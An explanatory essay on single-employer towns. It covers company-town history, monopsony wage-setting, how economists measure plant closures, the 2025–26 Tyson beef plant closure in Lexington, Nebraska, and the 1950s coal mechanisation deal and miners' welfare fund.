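# What single-employer towns reveal about communities whose economic value disappears

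## What is a single-employer town, and how can its people lose their economic value?

A single-employer town is a place where one firm or plant provides so many of the jobs that its closure would threaten the whole local economy. Coal camps, textile towns and places with one large slaughterhouse or car factory can all be examples. A company town is a single-employer town in which the employer also owns most of the housing and shops. Company towns had mostly disappeared from the United States by the middle of the twentieth century, but single-employer towns still exist there.

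While the plant is hiring, the residents are economically necessary, meaning that someone with money or power depends on their work. The employer then has a reason to keep them housed and fit to work, and investors and officials have a reason to care whether the town functions. If the plant closes or replaces its workers with machines, those reasons mostly disappear. The later history of such towns is evidence of how institutions treat people they no longer need, and artificial intelligence may put far more people in that position.

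### How much dependence is enough?

The term "single-employer town" has no widely accepted definition, and places where one company employs most of the workers are very rare. *One-company towns*, by the economist Simon Commander for IZA World of Labor, gives a rough measure from research on Russia. A company that employs 5% of the local population is likely to account for more than a third of local jobs in manufacturing and mining. A manufacturer that employs 10% will almost certainly shape the whole local economy.

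A plant that employs 5% of a town's population employs a larger share of its workforce, because the population includes children and pensioners. In an imaginary town of 20,000 people, 9,000 of whom have jobs, a plant with 1,000 workers employs 5% of the population and 11% of the workforce. Many of the other 8,000 work in shops, schools, clinics and building firms, which get part of their income from the plant's wages and taxes. So the plant's share of the jobs understates how much of the town's income depends on it.

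Russia has made "monotown" an official status. Ivanova and Aleksandrova (2019) count 313 monotowns in 2014, with almost 20% of the country's urban population. The United States had over 2,500 company towns at their peak, with up to 3% of the population, according to IZA World of Labor. In some regions, though, most miners lived in one. Boyd, in *The Company Town*, cites the US Coal Commission, a federal inquiry of the early 1920s, which found that 65 to 80% of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns. The figure was 10 to 20% in most of the Midwest, where towns already existed when the mines opened.

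### Why firms built towns

That regional pattern suggests the simplest motive, which is that a firm opening a mine where nobody lives has to house the miners. In Gary, West Virginia, for example, a U.S. Steel subsidiary began operations in a remote valley in 1902 to supply coal for the company's blast furnaces. Garay, in *U.S. Steel and Gary, West Virginia*, calls the company the sole reason for the town's existence. Gary was a cluster of a dozen company towns, with 15,000 residents according to e-WV, the online West Virginia encyclopedia. It had no city government, and Singh (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns*, describes the company's general superintendent as an unelected mayor who could evict residents.

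Pullman, Illinois, stood just south of Chicago, so remoteness does not explain why it became a single-employer town. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, began building it in 1880 to attract and keep skilled workers, and by the autumn of 1883 more than 8,000 people lived there. The houses were good for their time. According to the National Park Service's *A Brief Overview of the Pullman Story*, the company set rents to earn 6% on its investment but never earned that much. The company also had control over its tenants. WTTW's *Loyalty or Control?* describes a ban on alcohol for residents and an unwritten understanding that tenants were somewhat safer from lay-offs than workers who lived elsewhere. When orders fell in 1893, the company cut wages but did not lower rents. Workers went on strike in 1894, and the Illinois Supreme Court later ordered the company to give up the town.

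Lowell, Massachusetts, is older and fits the definition less neatly, because several corporations ran its mills and it depended on one industry more than on one firm. Boston merchants founded it in 1821 beside a waterfall that could drive their machinery, and by the 1850s it had 40 textile mills and over 10,000 mill workers, according to the National Park Service's *Massachusetts*. At first, most of the workers were young women from farms. *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City* (Dublin, 1992) recounts that by the mid-1830s firms required women without family in the city to live in company boardinghouses, whose keepers had to report misconduct to management. Wage cuts in 1834 and 1836 still led to stoppages, and the National Park Service's *The Mill Girls of Lowell* notes that the boardinghouses often became centres of organising.

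### What ties residents to the employer

Wages are the obvious link between a town and its main employer, and a weakening employer can lower them well before it closes. IZA World of Labor cites a 1999 study of one-company towns in Kazakhstan, which found that earnings fell by about 1.5% when the share of the population working for the main firm fell by 1%.

Housing is a more complicated tie. Leases in coal towns usually lasted only as long as the job, and Boyd gives the typical notice as five days, so a miner who was fired or went on strike could lose his home within the week. Marginal Revolution's *In Defense of the Company Town* (2015) argues that renting still left workers freer than owning would have, because a tenant can leave when a better job comes up elsewhere. Renting from the employer seems to make it easier to leave in good times but puts the worker's home at risk in a dispute.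 Owning a house protects against eviction, but the house is worth much less once the plant has gone, when the owner may need the money to move.

When one company dominates a town, it supplies most of the local government's revenue and sometimes provides public services itself. Ivanova and Aleksandrova note that in the Soviet Union, a town's core plant was responsible for schools, health care, heat, water and electricity, in settlements of between 5,000 and 700,000 people. If a plant like that fails, residents lose their clinic and heating along with their pay, and there may be no other body with the money to take over. Workers' skills also make it hard to leave, because someone who has spent twenty years learning one plant's machinery may have little to offer another employer.

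Governments also depend on the employer. Officials fear a sudden jump in local unemployment, so a dominant firm can lobby for subsidies, and jobs can be kept for political reasons, at least for a while, after they lose their economic value. Commander, Nikoloski and Plekhanov (2011), in *Employment concentration and resource allocation*, found signs of significant labour hoarding in Russian one-company towns, where firms appeared to keep more workers than production required.

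### Did the company store trap the miners?

An employer with no local rivals can hold wages down. Economists call a labour market with a single buyer a monopsony. Suppose a mine employs 100 men at $10 a day, and has to raise the wage by 0.2% to attract 1% more workers. To hire the 101st man, it must offer $10.02 and pay the other hundred the same. The new man therefore costs $10.02 plus two cents for each of the others, or $12.02. So the mine stops hiring once another man would add less than about $12 a day to its revenue, although it pays each man only about $10.

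Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, give the general rule. Let ε be the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of its workforce an employer loses by cutting wages 1%. Then:

(value of the last worker's output − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ ε

The size of the gap depends on how readily workers can leave. In the example, ε is 5 and the gap is a fifth of the wage. If workers leave in large numbers at the first pay cut, ε is very large and the gap is close to zero.

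Records from the early 1900s contradict most of the popular story that coal miners could not leave because companies paid them in scrip, a private currency for use at the company store, and overcharged them there until they were trapped by debt (Fishback 1986, *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*). Scrip was an advance on payday, when miners received cash. Miners were generally not in debt to the store, and its prices were generally similar to those at independent stores nearby. Boyd reports that Fishback also found that companies seldom carried a debt for longer than two weeks and that rents were normal by the standards of independent communities. The records of one firm, Stonega Coke and Coal, show that 16 to 37% of the men who came to its mines on company-arranged transport between 1910 and 1923 left without working, often for other mines, which is hard to reconcile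 with the idea that miners were captive.

Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, tested the same idea with county data on nonunion West Virginia mines from 1897 to 1932. An employer that cut wages by 1% would have lost at least 2% of its workforce within the year, and most of its workforce in the long run. By the formula, an employer that considered only the current year might have opened a gap of up to 50%, while one that planned ahead would have pushed wages down by only about 5%. Boal partly credits the railways, because the lines that mines needed to ship coal also carried passengers.

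Boyd reads the coalfields differently. A food price index Boyd built from the Coal Commission's data showed prices as much as 15% lower in the districts where the fewest miners lived in company towns. After adjusting for those prices, incomes in a district like Illinois were roughly 70% higher. Boyd suggests that miners moved easily between mines in the same district but not between districts. Unions may explain some of the income gap, since union fields paid far more than nonunion ones by the mid-1920s. But that does little to excuse company towns, because employers used them to keep unions out. Singh describes employers evicting strikers, restricting visitors and, in Logan County, West Virginia, paying the sheriff to have union sympathisers assaulted.

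Rubens (2024) estimates in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption* that Illinois mine owners took a third of the industry's surplus in 1890 and almost half by 1902.

So the debt-trap story looks mostly false, and evictions and the suppression of unions are better evidence of employer power. The miners were protected because they could quit and find work at another mine, but that protection fails when the whole district stops hiring.

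### Four ways a town's labour loses value

An underpaid miner is still a miner somebody needs. Four different events can end the need itself.

The resource a town depends on can run out. William Faulkner's 1932 novel *Light in August*, which Singh quotes, describes a town whose sawmill will use up all the timber within reach in seven years. Some of the machinery and most of the men will then leave on freight cars. The town is fictional, but this kind of depletion is common in logging and mining, and people can often see it coming.

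Demand for the town's product can fall, as it did for Pullman's railway cars in 1893. Nobody then earns much from the product, and the jobs may come back if orders recover.

Production can move elsewhere. According to the National Park Service's *Capital and Agents House*, owners in the 1920s and 1930s shut Lowell's mills, sold them or reorganised them in the South, where taxes and labour conditions suited them better. The companies had already stopped reinvesting in the old buildings. People still bought cotton cloth, but Lowell's last surviving mill had shut by the mid-1950s, well before the city recovered.

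Mechanisation can also replace workers while production continues. The mine owner still sells the coal but pays less in local wages. Monopsony gives employers more reason to buy machines, because an employer with more power over wages keeps more of the gain from them. Rubens estimates that a substantial increase in employers' bargaining power (one standard deviation) would have raised the use of coal-cutting machines in Illinois by 21%.

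Real declines combine these causes. Between 1955 and 1960, coal production in Gary fell by 28% and the workforce by 38%. Singh attributes the cuts largely to foreign competition, but competition alone doesn't explain why the workforce shrank more than production. Output per worker rose by about 16% (0.72 ÷ 0.62), so the company was also getting more coal from each remaining miner, through machines, by closing its least productive workings, or both. The mix of causes matters when residents ask for compensation, because a company with an exhausted mine may have little money left, while one that has moved or mechanised may be doing very well.

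### Measuring what a closure does

When a town's main employer cuts jobs, other local jobs disappear too. The job multiplier is the total number of jobs lost in the local economy for each job lost at the main employer, including the original job. Suppose a plant cuts 1,000 jobs, and each lost job eliminates 0.3 of another local job because households spend less in shops and the plant's suppliers lose orders. The 300 people who lose those other jobs also cut their spending, which eliminates another 90 jobs, then 27, and so on. The total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1,430 jobs, so the multiplier is 1.43. If each lost job eliminated half of another, the multiplier would be 2. Some economists leave out the original job and would report 0.43 and 1 for the same two cases, which makes published figures easy to misread.

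The multiplier is smaller where people already shop in the next town, and larger where the plant buys from local suppliers. It can also hide gains at some firms that offset losses at others. IZA World of Labor cites evidence that mines support local builders and services but can hurt other nearby firms that sell to outside markets. A closure should therefore hit builders and shops hardest. If the town has another firm that sells to outside markets, the closure might help it by freeing up workers.

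Some of the jobs that disappear after a closure would have gone anyway, so researchers estimate the closure's effect using a comparison group of similar towns or workers that had no closure. Suppose a town drops from 10,000 jobs to 8,000 in the five years after its mill shuts, while similar towns with working mills drop from 10,000 to 9,500. The town lost 2,000 jobs but would probably have lost about 500 anyway, so the estimated effect of the closure is a loss of 1,500 jobs.

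This comparison works only if the towns would have followed the same path without the closure. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the towns followed similar paths beforehand. Often they did not, because owners tend to close plants that are already failing. A town whose mill had gone years without investment, as Lowell's had, was probably declining before the mill closed, so blaming the closure for all the later decline overstates its effect. Using neighbouring towns for comparison can understate it, because they may also have lost customers when the plant closed. Sometimes the groups differ in too many ways for a good comparison, as with miners in Illinois and West Virginia.

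It also matters whether a study follows places or people. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because a plant closes or cuts staff, not because of personal conduct. Displaced workers may move away and do well, but the town's statistics will no longer include them. If the best-paid residents leave, the town's average income falls even if no one who stayed has lost income. To learn what happened to the workers, researchers have to follow them wherever they go and compare them with similar workers whose plants stayed open.

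## What happens in the first year after the employer closes?

On 21 November 2025, Tyson Foods, one of the four largest beef packers in the United States, gave 60 days' notice that it would close its plant in Lexington, Nebraska. The plant employed 3,212 people in a town of about 11,000. That equals almost 30% of the population, well above the rough 10% threshold from Russia. It is too early to know whether the town will recover, but economists published forecasts within weeks of the announcement, and there are now enough figures to start checking them.

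### Why Tyson left

Tyson said it was shrinking its beef business, which had lost more than $1 billion in 2025, according to an article by the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system. The company did not cite automation. Cattle were also scarce. Packers bid against each other for animals, so a small national herd raises their costs and leaves their plants partly idle. The Lexington plant could slaughter almost 5,000 cattle a day, about 4.8% of the US total. According to Dennis and Thompson's *Economic Impacts of the Tyson Beef Plant Closure in Lexington, Nebraska* (2025), none of the big four packers had permanently closed a major plant during the shortage until then. Tyson also announced that it would run its plant in Amarillo, Texas, on a single shift. It later shut two more beef facilities, according to the AG Information Network of the West's *Tyson Foods Closes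 Two More Beef Facilities Amid Historic Cattle Shortage*.

Lexington most resembles a mining town whose ore has run low. But a cattle herd can grow back, so residents had some reason to hope that another packer would take over the building.

Hardly anyone in town had prepared for the closure. Clay Patton, vice president of the local chamber of commerce, told Western Ag Network that Tyson had recently tried to quash rumours of even a slowdown (*Lexington Hopes for Compassion from Tyson*, 2025). Patton compared the announcement to a "Dear John letter" because it came with no plan to retrain or relocate anyone. Nebraska has since passed a law requiring 90 days' notice, but the governor signed it in April 2026, three months after the plant stopped processing cattle.

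### How many jobs would the state lose?

A month after the announcement, Dennis and Thompson, two economists at the University of Nebraska, estimated that the closure would cause the state to lose 7,003 jobs, $530 million a year in labour income and $3.28 billion a year in output. Output is total business sales and already includes labour income, so adding the two would count that income twice. Labour income is a better guide to what residents stood to lose, because much of a packing plant's output is the value of the cattle it buys.

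The estimate comes from an input-output model, which uses data on what industries and households buy from each other to trace how a loss in one place spreads. Dennis and Thompson matched the jobs in Tyson's layoff notice to typical wages and added 50% for benefits, which gave average compensation of $94,169 per worker. The model then added the jobs that depended on the plant's purchases and on its workers' spending. This brought the total to 7,003 jobs, compared with 3,212 at the plant itself, for a job multiplier of 2.18.

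Dennis and Thompson assume that Nebraska's farmers go on raising as many cattle as before and that corn growers lose nothing, because ethanol plants and grain elevators would buy any corn that cattle no longer eat. Both assumptions lower the estimate, but other parts of the method raise it. The calculation subtracts nothing for workers who find new jobs and does not appear to count any extra work at other Nebraska plants that receive Lexington's cattle. The estimate is therefore a better measure of how much activity depended on the plant than of how many Nebraskans would still be out of work a few years later.

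Dennis and Thompson estimate annual losses of $23 million in state income tax, $10 million in state sales tax and $2.8 million in local sales tax in Dawson County, which contains Lexington. The county figure is probably too high. They assume that people spend 35% of their income on taxable goods, and the local tax rate is 1.5%, so a $2.8 million loss implies about $530 million of lost income. That is the income loss for the entire state, and some of that income would have been spent elsewhere in Nebraska.

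### Could unemployment reach 27%?

McCoy (2026), in *Mass Layoffs Can Disproportionately Disrupt Small Communities*, projected that unemployment in Dawson County could rise from 2.9% to more than 27% within three years. The projection uses averages from a study of US layoffs by Foote, Grosz and Stevens. For each person laid off, a county loses 1.2 jobs in total, and its labour force shrinks by 0.19 people. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, so it shrinks when people move away, retire or stop looking.

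Dawson County had a labour force of about 13,900, which makes the projection easy to reproduce:

| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 13,900 | −610 (0.19 × 3,212) | 13,290 |
| Employed | 13,497 | −3,854 (1.2 × 3,212) | 9,643 |
| Unemployed | 403 | +3,244 | 3,647 |
| Unemployment rate | 2.9% | | 27.4% |

The multiplier of 1.2 is far below the university's estimate of 2.18, partly because McCoy's figure covers one county and the university's covers the state. The 1.2 also reflects what happened after real layoffs, when some workers found new jobs and other employers expanded.

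The unemployment rate depends heavily on how many people leave. If the county lost the same 3,854 jobs but all 3,212 Tyson workers moved away, the labour force would fall to 10,688 and the unemployment rate would be just under 10%. The Nebraska Farm Bureau's *Labor and Layoffs* repeats McCoy's forecast of nearly 30% unemployment and also says that the county will probably keep very little of the Tyson workforce. These claims are unlikely to both be true, because if most of the workers leave, too few unemployed people will remain in the county to produce a rate that high.

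McCoy's Kansas City Fed bulletin describes 27% as a possible upper limit for much the same reason. The averages come from places of many sizes, and in small counties more people seem to leave the labour force. McCoy looked at counties with fewer than 50,000 people where an employer had announced at least 500 layoffs since 2000. In the year after the layoffs, employment fell by 1.2% and the labour force by 1.7%. In an imaginary county with 9,700 people working and 300 looking for work, those changes would leave about 9,584 working and 246 looking. The unemployment rate would fall from 3% to 2.5%, even though 116 fewer people had jobs.

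These small counties are only a rough guide to Lexington. McCoy looked at them before and after the layoffs but had no comparison group. Most of the layoffs were much smaller relative to the county. Tyson's layoffs affected over 23% of Dawson County's labour force, the largest share in any county of that size since a closure in Fairfield County, South Carolina, in 2017. A county can absorb 500 workers more easily than 3,212, particularly if several other employers are hiring. McCoy also found that employment and the labour force had not returned to their earlier levels three years after the layoffs.

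### What the first figures show

Processing at the Tyson plant ended on 20 January 2026. In the week ending 24 January, 3,043 people in Nebraska filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska jobless claims surge after Tyson plant closure* (2026). That was about 2,160 more than the week before and the most in any week outside the pandemic since December 2011.

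The county's unemployment rate was still 3.4% in January, because the monthly figures describe the middle of the month, when the plant was open. The rate rose to nearly 17% in February, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Lexington to buy some Tyson assets in bid to rebuild* (2026). By April it was 19.9%, the highest in the state, according to Wendling's *Nebraska seeks temporary Medicaid work requirements exemption for Dawson County* (2026). The April figure is preliminary and not seasonally adjusted, but a rise this large cannot be seasonal.

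Within three months, unemployment had risen from 2.9% to 19.9%, about 70% of the way to McCoy's 27%. If the labour force was still 13,900, about 2,770 people were unemployed, 2,360 more than before the closure. Tyson's notice covered 3,212 workers, about 850 more than that increase, even before counting anyone who lost a job at another business.

Some of the missing workers were still at the plant. Tyson kept a couple of hundred people on to shut it down, and WARN Firehose's *WARN Act Layoffs in Dawson County, Nebraska* lists a separate Tyson notice for 294 workers that seems to cover them. Mohler (2026) reported in *Locals ask what's next for Tyson* that the plant did not close fully until late July. Other workers had commuted from neighbouring counties, so they would count as unemployed there. The rest had found work, moved away or stopped looking.

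We can't tell from the unemployment rate alone which of these was most common. McCoy's arithmetic gives a rate of 19.9% if 0.58 people leave the labour force for each layoff instead of 0.19, but also if the county loses 0.89 jobs per layoff instead of 1.2. In the first case people would be leaving the town, and in the second many of its workers would be finding jobs nearby.

Other businesses are showing early signs of damage. Taxable sales in the county were more than 11% lower in January 2026 than in January 2025, according to state revenue figures cited by Nebraska Public Media. Most workers drew their usual pay for the first twenty days of that month, so many households had probably started saving before they lost any income. However, a single month's sales can fall for other reasons. Fortrex, which cleans food plants, also filed a notice covering 139 workers in Lexington, presumably because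 it had lost the Tyson contract.

The closure barely shows in Nebraska's statewide unemployment rate. The rate was 3.0% in January, 3.1% in February and March, and 2.9% from June to September, according to the Nebraska Department of Labor's *News Releases* (2026). An economy the size of Nebraska's can lose a plant with 3,212 workers and still have the same unemployment rate as the year before. State officials paid attention to Lexington even though the state's labour market gave them little reason to.

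### What help did the workers get?

The first questions were about health insurance, bills and food. Rocio Casonova, the youth librarian in Lexington, told the Kansas City Fed that people came to the library and telephoned for help because they already knew her. The Lexington Community Foundation and an anonymous donor set up an emergency relief fund, which the charity Lutheran Family Services helped distribute. It paid for things like bills and food vouchers until workers found another job. Nuria Lemus, who co-owns a restaurant in the town, said the fund was never meant to be a long-term solution.

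The state began helping workers before the Tyson plant in Lexington closed. The Omaha Daily Record listed a telephone hotline, a job fair in early January and sessions, beginning on 29 December, where workers could register on the state's employment website. Registering early mattered because workers used the same website to claim unemployment benefits. Labour department staff were there to help on the day the plant closed. In March the department held two hiring events and offered help writing résumés in several languages, and in April it ran a workshop on unemployment benefits. Another session followed in July for the last Tyson workers.

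Most of this help was information and introductions to employers, which are useful when there are vacancies within reach. Central Community College also began retraining displaced workers, according to the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen, Senators and Agency Leaders Part of Lexington Leaders Meeting*. The state announced a larger retraining programme on 30 October, more than nine months after the closure. It was open to workers across Nebraska who had lost jobs to automation, other technological change or recent large layoffs.

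Nebraska had just introduced a work requirement for some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. People in Lexington could therefore lose their insurance for not working soon after the town's main employer closed. Governor Jim Pillen asked for an exemption in June, and the federal government approved it in July. It applies to anyone who has lived in Dawson County at any point since 1 February, according to the state health department's notice *Dawson County Approved for Temporary Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (Nebraska DHHS, 2026).

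The exemption lasts while the county's unemployment rate is above 8% or 1.5 times the national rate, as Nebraska DHHS's *Work Requirements* explains. Unemployment falls when jobless people move away or stop looking for work, so residents who stay could lose the exemption before much more work is available.

### Who had already left?

Alejandro Gutierrez, who worked at the plant for ten years, told the Kansas City Fed that many friends and former co-workers had already moved for jobs, some to Columbus, Nebraska, and others to Garden City, Kansas. Other families were waiting for the school year to end. Some workers commuted to jobs in other towns and spent long periods away from their children. Gutierrez, whose father had been at the plant since 2002, wanted to stay but was thinking of applying to a beef plant in North Platte or moving to another state.

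Families who waited until summer to leave would still have been in Dawson County in April, so the 19.9% unemployment rate probably includes people who were about to move. Local leaders told the governor that many residents wanted to stay. This is compatible with Gutierrez's account, because people who want to stay may still have to leave to earn a living.

McCoy's projection for migration looks too low. The bulletin projects that after 3,212 layoffs, annual departures from the county would rise from 1,349 to 1,375 and arrivals would fall from 1,085 to 1,081. Net out-migration (departures minus arrivals) would therefore grow by only 30 people. But the bulletin also cites a finding that net out-migration rises by 0.08 percentage points for each 1% of the labour force laid off. A layoff of 23% would raise it by almost 2 percentage points. If the percentage refers to the county's population of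 about 25,000, that is an increase of more than 400 people. McCoy seems to have applied it to the 1,349 people who were already leaving each year.

### What the city bought

Tyson still owned the plant and the land around it, so the city could not plan for a new employer without the company. On 28 April the council authorised the city manager to negotiate for Tyson's wastewater plant, nearby farmland and access to a rail spur that connects to the Union Pacific railway, according to WLJ's *Lexington to acquire some Tyson Foods assets* (2026). The city and Tyson also said they would look for new users for the main plant.

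In October the Lexington city council ratified the purchase of about 420 acres from Tyson Foods, along with the wastewater facilities and their sewer lines and easements (Mohler, *Lexington City Council ratifies purchase of real estate from Tyson Foods*). Food processors produce large amounts of wastewater, so the facilities could make the site more attractive to them. But the city will have to maintain the facilities, and their largest user has gone.

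By November the community foundation was turning its emergency relief work into a long-term revitalisation effort, according to the Lexington Clipper-Herald's *Community Relief efforts evolve into long-term revitalization initiative* (2026). The city's purchase did not include the packing plant, so another meatpacker that wants to use it will have to make a deal with Tyson, which may not want a new competitor for scarce cattle.

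## What happens when machines replace the workers but production continues?

Tyson's plant in Lexington earned nothing that its former workers could ask to share once it stopped slaughtering cattle, but a mine that mechanises still earns money. In the 1950s the United Mine Workers of America, the main coal miners' union, tried to secure some of that money. It let companies replace its members with machines in exchange for higher wages and a royalty on each ton of coal. Cotton workers in the American South, who lost their jobs to machines at about the same time, had no union and received no royalty.

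### The 1950 bargain

By the late 1940s, bituminous (soft) coal, the kind most American mines produced, was losing customers to oil. John L. Lewis, the union's president, decided to encourage mechanisation instead of fighting it. According to David (2024) in *Mechanization Agreement*, Lewis reasoned that machines would cut costs and force the least efficient mines to close, and that the surviving companies could pay higher wages to fewer miners.

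The agreement that the union and the mine owners signed in March 1950, after a month-long strike, raised pay by 70 cents a day and the royalty from 20 to 30 cents a ton, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike*. In 1952, Lewis won a further raise of $1.90 on the basic daily wage of $16.35 and another 10 cents on the royalty, Time reported. The royalty then stayed at 40 cents until November 1971, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973).

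Mechanisation was under way before the agreement. Machines already loaded 69% of the coal from underground mines in 1950, according to the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016). A miner's daily output then grew faster, rising by 90% in the 1950s after a 30% rise in the 1940s. In 1948, companies had introduced the continuous mining machine, which cuts and loads coal without a break between the two jobs. They also opened more surface mines, where each worker produced more than twice as much as a worker underground.

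| | 1950 | 1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft coal mined (million tons) | 516.3 | 415.5 | −20% |
| Miners employed | 415,582 | 169,400 | −59% |
| Tons per miner per year | 1,242 | 2,453 | +97% |
| Tons per miner per day | 6.77 | 12.83 | +90% |
| Average value per ton | $4.84 | $4.69 | −3% |
| Royalty per ton | 30 cents | 40 cents | +33% |

The coal industry lost about 246,000 jobs between 1950 and 1960. Some would have disappeared even without new machines, because the country was buying less coal. At the 1950 output per miner, companies would have needed about 334,000 men to mine the coal produced in 1960, 81,000 fewer than they had in 1950. Higher output per miner accounts for the other 165,000 jobs, or two-thirds of the loss. Counting the productivity gain first and the fall in demand second raises that share to 83%. Demand later recovered, and in 1970 the mines produced 17% more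 coal than in 1950 with about a third as many miners.

It is hard to say how many jobs the union could have saved by resisting. Oil and gas were taking coal's customers, and expensive hand-loaded coal would have lost more of them. The value of a ton of coal fell slightly over a decade in which daily wages rose several times, so the machines probably kept some mines open. Continuous mining machines also harmed some of the miners who kept their jobs by filling the air with coal dust. e-WV's *Coal Mine Mechanization* reports that thousands more miners developed black lung, which could kill them.

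### Which miners lost their jobs first?

Loading machines replaced the men who shovelled coal into cars by hand. In West Virginia, machines loaded 2% of the coal in 1935 and 99% twenty years later, according to the state history page *From Shovels to Machines*. An earlier machine had created many of these jobs. *The Dynamics of Race and Ethnicity in the US Coal Industry* (Trotter, 2015) describes how undercutting machines reduced demand for skilled pick miners from about 1890. Companies then recruited a less skilled and more racially mixed workforce to load the coal.

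Black miners recalled that managers always put the first loading machines where Black men were working, according to e-WV's *African American Coal Miners*. The employment figures are at least consistent with this. Black miners made up more than 22% of West Virginia's coal workforce in 1930, about 17% in 1940 and less than 3% by the late twentieth century. If Black and white miners had lost jobs at the same rate, the Black share of the workforce would have stayed roughly the same.

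Deliberate placement of the machines can't be the whole explanation. The share fell in the 1930s, when hardly any West Virginia coal was machine-loaded, and according to e-WV, Black miners bore more than their share of unemployment in the Depression. If Black miners were also more likely to load by hand, they would have lost more jobs to the machines even under a fair-minded manager. Discrimination also limited laid-off Black miners' chances of finding other work.

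### How the fund worked

The royalty went into the Welfare and Retirement Fund. The union had won the first version in 1946, at 5 cents a ton, after the federal government seized the mines during a labour dispute. The 1950 agreement created a version of the fund that was a trust with three trustees, according to the federal judge Gesell (1971) in *Blankenship v. Boyle*. The union chose one trustee, the mine owners chose another, and those two chose a neutral third. Lewis was the union's trustee and the chairman. The neutral trustee was Josephine Roche, who also ran the fund day to day and, Gesell found, never disagreed with Lewis.

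The fund paid benefits mostly from current royalties, which made up over 97% of its receipts, rather than from income on savings. If companies had paid the royalty on every ton of soft coal, it would have raised $155 million in 1950 and $166 million in 1960, or $373 per working miner in 1950 and $981 in 1960. Revenue from a charge on wages would have fallen as companies cut jobs, but the charge on tonnage would have raised slightly more despite the much smaller workforce.

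Actual receipts were lower, because mines without a union contract did not pay the royalty. In the year to June 1968, the fund collected $163.1 million. At 40 cents a ton, that covers about 408 million tons, roughly three-quarters of the soft coal the country produced.

A miner could retire at 60 with a pension of $100 a month after 20 years of work. The fund also paid for hospital care for miners and their families, probably its greatest achievement. Many coalfield families had previously depended on doctors whom the mine owners chose and paid through deductions from wages. According to an article in the magazine Southern Exposure, the fund's staff searched the coalfields for disabled miners, some of whom had been in bed for decades, and sent them to leading rehabilitation centres. By the end of 1955 the fund had provided rehabilitation to 97,000 people. Of 1,113 who had been bedridden,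 1,041 learned to walk or to get around in a wheelchair.

Between December 1955 and May 1956 the fund opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, West Virginia and Virginia. *Miners Memorial Hospital Association* gives bed counts for four of them, ranging from 50 at Pikeville to 190 at Beckley. The hospitals had large outpatient departments and could treat the spinal injuries that mining accidents often caused. *Appalachian Regional Hospitals*, on e-WV, calls this care the best available at the time. The fund also helped set up clinics with salaried doctors, partly because it had caught other doctors performing unnecessary operations and overcharging.

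### Why the trustees cut off unemployed miners

The royalty protected the fund's income from mechanisation but not from the fall in coal sales. Meanwhile, more people needed help, since miners who lost their jobs also lost the wages that might have paid a doctor. The new hospitals were expensive, and as mines laid off workers, the fund covered fewer of the patients.

The trustees responded by cutting benefits. In 1954 they stopped paying $30 a month to totally disabled miners. From July 1960, unemployed miners lost their medical care one year after their last regular job with a company that had signed the union agreement. Southern Exposure reports that 35,000 miners lost their health cards in one day because of the new limit. Thousands of widows and other dependants lost theirs too. Seven months later the trustees reduced pensions from $100 to $75 a month.

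This rule was hardest on the miners machines had replaced first. A man who lost his job in 1955 had passed the time limit by 1960, while one who lost his that spring still had months of cover left. Black miners were often the first to lose their jobs, so they were presumably more likely to have passed the limit.

The pension rules had a similar effect. A miner needed 20 years of work within the 30 years before he applied. Suppose he started at 25, lost his job to a machine at 45 and applied at 60. He had worked for 20 years, but only 15 of them fell within the last 30, so he got no pension. When the trustees made pensions more generous in 1965, they relaxed this rule but kept it for anyone who had already left the industry.

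Between 1962 and 1966, the trustees even revoked about 7,000 health cards from miners who still had jobs, because their employers had not paid royalties. In eastern Kentucky, miners responded by travelling from mine to mine and shutting them down, according to Kentucky Oral History's *Appalachia*. This "roving picket" movement later became an organisation of unemployed miners that tried to make the people running federal anti-poverty programmes listen to poor people.

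In 1962 the trustees put the hospitals up for sale. A Presbyterian mission board bought them for $8 million, nearly all of it federal money. The hospitals have lasted much longer than the unemployed miners' right to free treatment. *Bringing Health Care to Appalachia*, a study of their long-run effects, found that counties with a union hospital still had far more beds per person in 2006 than similar counties. Appalachian Regional Healthcare's *Celebrating 70 Years of ARH* marks the system's anniversary in 2026.

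The federal government took over part of the fund's role in feeding and treating people the mines no longer employed. Singh notes that McDowell County, where Gary is, received the first food stamps of the modern programme in 1961.

### What the court found

In 1969 a group of miners and widows sued the fund's trustees, the union and the union's bank. The case took its name from Tony Boyle, who had become union president in 1963. Judge Gesell ruled in April 1971 that the trustees had repeatedly broken their duty to the people the fund existed to help.

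The trustees' worst breach was keeping large sums for twenty years in accounts that paid no interest at the National Bank of Washington, which the union controlled. In mid-1967 the idle cash came to $75 million, or 44% of the fund's assets. The mine owners' trustee had objected as early as 1950, but Lewis and Roche ignored him. Southern Exposure blames Boyle for the idle money, but Gesell attributed the scheme mainly to Lewis, Roche and the bank's president, and found that Boyle had urged Lewis to pay out more.

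Gesell found other breaches. The trustees had bought shares in electricity companies to help the union pressure them into burning union-mined coal. They had no right to revoke the 7,000 health cards. Their pension form wrongly implied that applicants had to belong to the union, and some local branches used it to collect hundreds of dollars in "back dues" from them.

The idle cash probably did not cause the cuts of 1960. In mid-1961 the fund had $14 million in these accounts, roughly one month's spending. Even at 4% interest, that would have earned about $560,000 a year, while the fund was spending well over $100 million a year. Gesell's figures imply that the fund's total resources fell from about $130 million in 1956 to $100 million in 1961, so the shortage was real.

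The excuse is much weaker for the later 1960s, when the fund had money again. In March 1968 its comptroller listed requested changes, including a pension increase and more help for unemployed miners, disabled miners and widows. The comptroller estimated that the items other than the pension increase would eventually cost over $35 million a year. In June 1969 Boyle became a trustee, falsely told the mine owners' trustee that Roche supported a pension increase, and got pensions raised from $115 to $150 a month. The increase cost about $30 million a year, which would have paid for most of the other items on the list. Gesell accepted that Boyle sincerely thought the pensioners deserved the increase, but attributed its timing to an approaching union election.

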